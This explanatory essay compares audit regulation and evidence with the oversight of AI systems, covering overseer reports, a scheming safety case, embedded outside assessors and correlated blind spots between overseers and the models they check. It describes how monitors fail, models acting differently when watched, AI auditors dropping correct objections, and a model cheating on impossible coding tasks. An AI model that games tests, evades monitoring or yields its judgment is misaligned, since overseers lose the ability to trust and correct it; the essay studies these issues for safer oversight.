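Some auditors asked whether one analysis could both help plan the audit and count as evidence that an account is correct. In the Board's example, software can show how much a company pays new suppliers, which helps the auditor decide where to look. It can also match every payment with an approved order and an invoice, which tests whether the expenses are real.

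Under the new rule, an auditor who uses a procedure for more than one purpose "should achieve each objective of the procedure". The draft also said the auditor should design the procedure for each purpose. Firms objected that this seemed to require auditors to know every purpose in advance, when an analysis often turns up useful evidence that nobody planned for. The Board dropped the reference to design.

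Without a purpose set in advance, a team can decide what a test proves after seeing the result. This is somewhat risky, because auditors in the interest-income experiment rated a weak test as stronger when its result was clean. As a safeguard, the audit file must state each test's purpose and explain how the test achieved it.

If an account carries a significant risk, including any risk of fraud, the auditor must perform a test of details, which examines items such as the date, amount or terms of a transaction. Comparing figures with what the auditor expects is not enough by itself. The CAQ suggested reconsidering the related presumption that such comparisons are unlikely to be sufficient, because software can now make them much more precise. The Board replied that it had found no example in its research or the comment letters of a comparison that was sufficient alone for a significant risk.

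### What an investigation has to settle

The old standards explained how to evaluate a sample, but not what to do about items that an auditor identified while testing selected items or a whole population. An auditor who identifies items for investigation in a test of details must now determine whether they indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls, individually and in combination. A hundred unexplained differences of $50 total only $5,000, but they may show that a control has stopped working.

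The auditor can sometimes investigate flagged items as a group. In the Board's example, customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved. If the contracts allow these differences and the company accounted for them properly, one explanation can cover them all. The auditor may need to investigate unrelated items separately.

The CAQ asked the Board to confirm that auditors may test a sample of similar flagged items. The Board left the choice to the auditor, who must obtain enough evidence to meet the objective of the test. It did not prohibit sampling these items or approve it in general.

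The CAQ also wanted the Board to confirm that an auditor needs no further tests if a well-designed test of the whole population flags nothing, but the Board declined. An auditor who matches every quantity invoiced with every quantity shipped may still have to examine some orders and cash receipts from outside the company, because the company produced both sets of figures. When the auditor tests only selected items, the new rules also require the auditor to judge whether the remaining items could contain a material misstatement, and to test them too if that is reasonably possible.

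### What inspectors found

US inspectors have repeatedly criticized how auditors handle a tool's inputs and exceptions. In the 2020 cycle, the PCAOB (2021) inspected 153 firms and reviewed parts of 617 audits. Bloomberg Tax's *Big Data Analysis Goes Under U.S. Audit Inspection Scrutiny* (2021) reported that some firms that used data tools on revenue had not followed their own policies or made sure the information was accurate.

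The PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2021 Inspection Observations* (2022) describes two specific failures. Some auditors used software to match customers' debts with cash receipts, but did not check whether the cash entries included unrelated receipts that needed separate testing. Some did not sufficiently consider what the exceptions in their revenue tests implied. The PCAOB's *Staff Update and Preview of 2022 Inspection Observations* (2023) again reports insufficient testing of the data used in software-assisted analysis.

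The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) gives the clearest count. In both the 2021 and 2022 cycles, about 17% of comment forms involved insufficient testing of whether data and reports were accurate and complete. Inspectors use comment forms to first tell a firm about a deficiency, so the figure is a share of those forms, not of audits. It also covers data that no analytic tool processed. The PCAOB gives no comparable figure for mishandled exceptions.

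None of these findings involves a calculation error by a tool. Tools may rarely make such errors, but inspectors would also have trouble noticing them. Inspectors can see from the file whether anyone tested the data, but they would probably have to repeat a calculation to find out that it was wrong.

### What belongs on the UK audit file

An audit team can't explain a neural network from scratch in every file, and the FRC warns that too much documentation takes time away from work that would improve the audit. Its June 2025 guidance on AI therefore divides the records between the firm's central staff and the audit team.

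| The firm may keep centrally | The team should keep on the audit file |
|---|---|
| How developers built the tool, and which data they used to train or test it | What the tool does, in brief, and why the team used it |
| When the tool is suitable | How this audit met those conditions, including how the team made sure the input data were complete and accurate |
| Which versions the firm approved, and when | The version used, and any settings, data or prompts the team entered |
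| Why the firm is confident that the tool works | Evidence that the central team approved it for this audit |
| Training and guidance, including ways to reduce automation bias | How the team used the output to reach its conclusion |

The more audits use a tool, the more of its documentation the firm can keep centrally. For instance, if the firm approves a tool for every audit, the approval need not appear in each audit file. A team that checks all of a language model's answers against the cited sources may need to record less about the model. The FRC (2025) stresses that its guidance creates no new requirements.

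Firms that buy a tool may not be able to find out how the vendor built it, so they can rely partly on independent assurance. Some vendors update their tools continuously without numbering the versions, in which case the firm has to record how it makes sure the tool remains suitable.

The guidance seems too lenient in letting a team that runs a tool several times use its judgment about whether to document each run or only the last. Teams often have good reasons to rerun a tool, as with the gift-card sales. But a file that contains only the last run doesn't show whether an earlier one flagged something that the final settings removed. Under the FRC's 2023 guidance on outliers, a team should have a justified reason to change the settings, and a reviewer can't judge that reason without knowing about the change.

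### Risks that regulators expect

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers newer technology and mostly describes possible failures rather than ones inspectors had found. It describes three ways AI could damage an audit.

A language model can invent facts, leave out something important or reason badly, and a small error can grow as one part of a system passes it to the next. An AI agent can also lose track of its task when it repeatedly shortens its instructions to fit its working space.

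An auditor may misuse correct output. In the FRC's example, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarizes the relevant sections. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the entire contracts and never looks for other obligations.

The firm's methods may also give too much weight to the output. An AI procedure can examine every item in a population, yet provide weaker evidence about each one than a traditional test would. The FRC allows firms to use such procedures as long as they don't overstate how persuasive the results are.

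The guidance recommends some human review or oversight, but accepts less of it when a tool has consistently produced good output in testing and staff know how to use it. This is sensible only if the tests resemble real audits.

US and UK regulators both discuss overreliance, but often mean different things by it. Investors who advise the PCAOB worried that auditors using analytics would rely too much on information from the company being audited. The FRC warns that a person who has to approve an AI agent's next step may show automation bias, which means trusting the tool's output too much. Inspectors have documented many failures to check the company's information, while the evidence that auditors trust a tool's answers too much comes mainly from experiments.

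### Four questions for an AI overseer's report

An AI overseer's report has the same problems as an auditor's analytic. The rules for auditors suggest that a reader should be able to answer four questions from the report.

| Question | Related audit requirement | What the report should show |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the inputs come from? | Check whether the company changed outside information | Who collected the transcripts or logs, whether any are missing, and who or what could have changed them |
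| Which claim does each test support? | Achieve each objective of a procedure | The claim next to each test, and what a clean result leaves open |
| What happened to every flag? | Determine whether flagged items indicate misstatements or weak controls | The outcome for each flag or group of flags, and any common cause |
| Could another person repeat the work? | Document the work so that an experienced outsider can understand it | The data, model versions, prompts and settings, and every run |

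The question about inputs matters most when the supervised AI system can write to its own logs. The system is then like the client who supplies the purchase-order file, and an overseer that reads only those logs can't detect what the system left out. The developer would need a second record that the system can't change.

A developer with 100,000 flags a week can't write a separate explanation for each one. The US rules would let an auditor group similar items, and the developer could do the same if the flags in a group have a common cause. Recording only that the filter removed them doesn't show whether they were harmless.

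The question about repeating the work is stricter than the audit standard, which requires only that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit can understand what the team did. The added strictness makes sense for language models because they can give different answers to the same question. If a developer runs an overseer five times and it raises an alarm twice, a report that includes only one of the runs without an alarm is misleading.

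### Evidence from the wrong case

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) tested whether AI-written reports reveal that their evidence is irrelevant. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and other policy documents about AI. In each report, the model had to identify the main issues, such as who must do what, and cite evidence for its findings. It wrote ten reports on each passage, with the same instructions but different supporting evidence each time, for a total of 600.

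Some of the evidence was notes about the passage itself. The rest described what happened inside another small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. These entries, such as labels for active internal features, came from interpretability tools, which try to make a model's internal activity readable. The report writer had instructions to cite an entry only if it directly supported a finding.

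Reviewers wrote their own account of each passage before they saw any reports. They then scored 240 reports, including those in the table, from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better except for misuse, which measures whether a report relied on irrelevant evidence or read too much into the evidence.

| Evidence supplied with the passage | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
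|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal model evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence alone hardly affected correctness, but it made the reports' claims less well supported. The reports were slightly more useful with both kinds of evidence than with notes alone, but misuse was still higher in all 60 cases. The combined evidence was also much larger, so the improvement may not come from combining the two kinds.

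The most important test gave the model internal evidence from a different case without telling it. The model cited almost as much of this evidence as when the evidence belonged to the right case (9.65 citations per report, compared with 10.13). Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, meaning that these reports were mostly right about the policy but cited evidence that had nothing to do with it. Only three of the 39 contained a warning that the evidence was weak.

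A reader who checked only the conclusions or counted citations would have thought well of most of those 39 reports. Asking where the inputs came from would have exposed the problem, provided that each entry had a case number and someone compared it with the passage. Asking which claim each entry supported could also have exposed it. Repeating the work would not have helped if the second person used the same package, so a repeat needs to start from the original source. The experiment included no flags to resolve, so it doesn't test whether reviewers need to ask how flags were resolved.

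The result comes from one small model, and the best current models might notice the mismatch more often. The model could also ignore the evidence and still get the right answer from the passage, but an overseer that reports on an agent's behavior may have only the logs. If someone gave it the wrong logs, its conclusion would probably be wrong too, and its report might sound as convincing as a correct one.

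### An outside review of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. DeepMind argues that to do this, an AI system would have to understand its own situation and hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can. It tested the model on tasks meant to measure these abilities and concluded that the model lacked the necessary combination.

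*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument and making its tests public. But they argued that a safety case needs much more than test results, including a description of the complete system, an analysis of how it could cause harm, and safety requirements based on that analysis. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. The case was for "internal deployment", which could mean deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

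The reviewers also argued that even if the tests correctly show the model is bad at hiding its actions, this result supports the conclusion only if severe harm requires that skill. DeepMind's argument relies on the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short, intuitive argument for this premise, although DeepMind had labeled the support "threat modelling and examples".

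They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In both cases, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

The CrowdStrike case is stronger than the Knight Capital case. DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which for financial losses meant more than $1 billion. Knight Capital lost less than half that amount. Both examples weaken the premise even though they were accidents. DeepMind could reply that its argument concerns deliberate sabotage, but a saboteur could make the same kind of change and pass it off as a mistake. More tests of the model's stealth would not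 fix this weakness in the premise.

Auditors rarely face this much doubt about what a conclusion covers, because their opinion names a company, a set of financial statements and a period, and accounting rules define an error. A developer has to define these things for its own claim, so an overseer's report should also state which system it covers, where people will use it, and when the conclusion expires. The expiry date is especially important for AI because, as the reviewers point out, developers are actively improving some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. The reviewers also want developers to specify in advance, in the safety case, what observed behavior would invalidate it.

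## Independence, shared errors and other differences between the two cases

An AI overseer's report can document its inputs, tests and flags properly and still mislead its readers, because the developer may control the overseer or the overseer may have the same blind spots as the model it checks. Audits differ from AI oversight in both respects, and such differences can make the audit record too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to how well AI oversight will work. The record is too pessimistic in two ways already described, since an AI system can investigate every flag using few resources and a developer can plant faults to learn what its overseer misses. It is too optimistic about how long a test result stays valid, because developers replace models quickly.

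### Who pays the auditor

A listed company pays the firm that audits it, and can hire a different firm later. The auditor works for investors' benefit but may lose the client by objecting to the accounts. US law has tried to limit this conflict since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act put auditors of public companies under outside oversight and restricted the other services they could sell to their audit clients. Companies still pay their auditors, though, and a proposal to make them change auditors regularly failed despite support from three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

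A field experiment on pollution audits in India gives some idea of how much this matters. In Gujarat, plants likely to pollute heavily must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new system.

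Under the old system, the regulator recertified auditors every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, then roughly $480, for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

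The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

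The colleges also repeated some measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to the repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

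Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the figure was 59% in the repeat measurements. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

Average pollution from the plants was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, or 0.11 to 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

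Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at plants under the new system, so better auditors can't explain the result. But the researchers tested the four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though the researchers did not randomize its timing.

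The 29% figure can't be used to estimate how often financial auditors file false reports, because they face inspections that Gujarat's auditors did not. Competent people with the right instruments can produce bad evidence if their income depends on it, and that finding probably does carry over. A developer that runs an overseer on its own model is less independent than a financial auditor and closer to a plant that measures its own emissions, so the audit record is too optimistic a guide to how well that arrangement will work.

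An AI overseer has no fee to lose, but its independence can fail in other ways. In an experiment described in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, AI auditors sometimes dropped a correct objection after the audited AI system gave its side without offering new evidence.

### Proposals for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims, using information the developers don't publish. The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the assumptions behind it stopped being true.

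The proposal has four assurance levels. The first matches the best current practice and would be the baseline for all leading developers. The second is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors at this level see more nonpublic information and rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors at the fourth level could rule out significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, for technical and organizational reasons.

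Financial auditors already have to seek reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material fraud, including fraud by management. If Brundage and colleagues are right, AI auditors can't yet offer much protection against a developer that tries to deceive them.

To keep auditors independent, the proposal would make them disclose financial ties, impose a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies, and standardize contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. It would also create a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports that urgency. Auditors there filed false readings despite certification, rotation and the threat of losing a license, until someone other than the audited company chose them, paid them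 and checked their work.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions. The table describes the lowest and highest grades for each question.

| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The developer reviews itself | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access |
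| What does the auditing system run on? | The same model as the system it checks | A check that uses no trained model |
| Who could have altered the evidence? | The audited agent, because the evidence is its own account | Nobody, because secure hardware vouches for each record as the system creates it |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. Suppose a developer pays an outside firm (grade 2), the firm uses an overseer built on the model it is checking (grade 0), and the evidence is logs that the developer controls (grade 1). The overall grade is 0. An ordinary financial audit could get at most 2 on the first question, because the client pays the auditor.

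Taking the lowest grade is crude, because the audit in the example would still get 0 even if tamper-proof logs improved it. But the rule does stop a developer from advertising its outside auditor while keeping quiet about the shared model.

Evidence can also get a good grade and still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded digital fingerprints of 3,413 public web addresses but had to exclude 82 because its software might have read only part of the page. A fingerprint of part of a page can still be genuine, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

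They also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure is an illustration of their model rather than a measurement, and it depends on values they assumed, including that 90% of the misses by an auditor from the same model family as the agent share a cause with the agent's.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

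In late 2026, two leading AI developers began letting outsiders work inside their companies. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). A Ukrainian news report gives the main terms (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026).

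In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has its own agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the terms of its six-week pilot in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six researchers with company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, plus selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents |
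| Publication | METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other nonpublic information |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it finds them justified | Transluce may say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

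Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides it with computing power, equipment and a workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the unredacted report. Apollo Research has more time than Transluce, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

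Critics mainly objected that these terms fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but found that the program did not meet Altman's pledge.

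Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Before the October terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff and would have no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but that rule does not address social ties.

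Transluce is more independent than a financial auditor in how it is paid, but it has much less authority. A financial auditor can withhold a clean opinion, and a listed company can't go without an audit. The terms that Transluce published don't make a model's release depend on Transluce's findings. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a serious gap, because an agent can do damage inside a company long before the public can use it. The audit record is therefore also too optimistic a guide to outside assessment, at least while assessors depend on the developer's permission.

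### When an overseer shares the model's blind spots

An overseer can be fully independent of the developer and still fail, if it overlooks the same things as the model it checks. Suppose a coding agent reviews its own work and misses 10% of security flaws, and an overseer that then reviews the code also misses 10%. If each misses a share p of the faults, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

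Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the two always miss the same faults. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The table uses p = 10%.

| Correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of the agent's misses that the overseer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
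| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If the agent's and the overseer's errors have a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many faults get past both systems as when the correlation is 0. A normal test of the overseer would not reveal this, because the overseer still catches 90% of all faults. But it is more likely to miss the faults that the agent has already missed, which are the ones that matter most. A developer should therefore also test the overseer on those faults.

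A less accurate overseer can be the better choice if its mistakes differ from the agent's. If the agent errs in 10% of cases, an overseer that errs half the time, independently of the agent, leaves undetected errors in 5% of cases. That is slightly better than the 5.5% left by an overseer that errs only 10% of the time but whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's.

Adding more overseers of the same kind helps surprisingly little. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to work out how many independent opinions a group of n correlated reviewers is worth:

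n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more reviewers with the same correlation never raises that number above two. If all the models share a blind spot that covers 5% of faults, at least 5% will escape however many models check. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. By the same calculation, that implies a correlation of about 0.44.

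Separate development doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. In an experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have by chance, presumably because some inputs are hard for everyone.

An AI overseer may be another copy of the model it supervises, and so share its blind spots. Audit teams also share blind spots, because colleagues have similar training and reviewers read the same file, but software that matches sales to bank receipts has little in common with the clerk who entered the sales. In this respect, the audit record overstates how well AI oversight will work, and the overstatement grows with the similarity between the two models.

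### Measuring how similar the mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much language models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement one would expect by chance. In its simplest form, which earlier researchers developed for image classifiers, it is

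similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5%, the same figure as in the table above. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer. Scores on the refined measure can't be put directly into the joint-miss formula as ρ.

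One study sorted 130 AI models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On both of its multiple-choice tests, the more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

The researchers also tested whether AI judges favor models like themselves. Nine models graded written answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, and the correlation averaged 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for all nine judges.

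In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model above a larger Llama model that was more accurate. It graded the small Qwen model as 71% correct and the Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

These are correlations, and nobody has yet tested whether the favoritism disappears when a model is made less similar but its abilities stay the same. The models also predate the current generation, and exam questions differ from safety faults. Still, a developer has good reason to check how similar its overseer is to the supervised model before relying on the overseer's approval. A dissimilar overseer may be hard to get, since using a competitor's model could mean giving that competitor confidential transcripts.

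### Ten papers with one assumption

Shared errors can also undermine a conclusion that rests on many pieces of evidence. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents is trying to deceive anyone.

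They argue that experts can reliably agree on whether a proof or a piece of code is correct, but find it much harder to agree on what an experiment with a small model implies about a larger one. People's judgment on such questions is also often wrong in consistent ways. Agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice. These agents also produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each paper.

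The individual results then have to be combined. In the researchers' example, AI agents write ten papers, each with evidence that a new model isn't scheming. The combined evidence is strong if the papers are independent, but if they all rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, all ten can be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten papers has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%.

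Bowkis and colleagues argue their case without an experiment, and they acknowledge that human researchers share assumptions too. Their claim that AI makes the problem worse depends mainly on agents having the same weights, training and data, which fits what Goel and colleagues measured. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing scalable oversight methods, including debate, have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

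Auditors partly address the same problem by checking the company's own records against documents from outside. An AI developer could similarly include some evidence that doesn't depend on the same model or theory as the rest. But independent evidence can be harder to recognize than an outside document, because ten papers may share an assumption that nobody has thought to write down.

### When the subject of the check can adapt

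People who commit fraud learn what auditors test. A manager who knows that the auditor always examines payments above a certain amount has a reason to keep false payments below that amount. The plants in Gujarat had a similar opportunity, because auditors scheduled their visits in advance and a plant could run its pollution controls just for the day. This is one reason the unannounced repeat measurements were valuable.

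An overseen AI system may also respond to being overseen, and Apollo Research reports that awareness of oversight affects how models behave.

Most experiments on auditors use a fixed case file that can't change in response to what the auditor does, so their results are too optimistic when the subject of the check can adapt. Figures on restatements and inspections come from real companies and already reflect some adaptation, so they are less likely to be too optimistic.

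### No restatement for a safety claim

Accounting standards define what counts as a misstatement. Restatements reveal only some of the misstatements that auditors miss, but auditors, regulators and researchers can learn from those restatements and from bankruptcies that follow a clean opinion.

Safety has no equally settled measure. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can responsibly put an advanced AI system where it could do serious harm to find out whether it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these show about the system in question. Later results expose earlier mistakes in most fields, but the first sign that a safety assessment was wrong could be the harm it was meant to prevent.

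The contrast is partly one of degree. Accounts also contain estimates with no single right answer, such as a bank's allowance for loan losses, and many narrow questions about AI systems have clear answers. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, a figure that anyone with the logs and the tests can check.

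For such narrow questions, the audit record is a fair or even pessimistic guide, because testers can know the right answer in advance. It is too optimistic a guide to the broad claim that a system is safe. If an audit firm signs off on bad accounts, the error may surface within a few years and give the firm a reason to change its methods. A developer that wrongly calls a model safe may see nothing go wrong before retiring it, and would then have no reason to doubt the method when assessing the next model.
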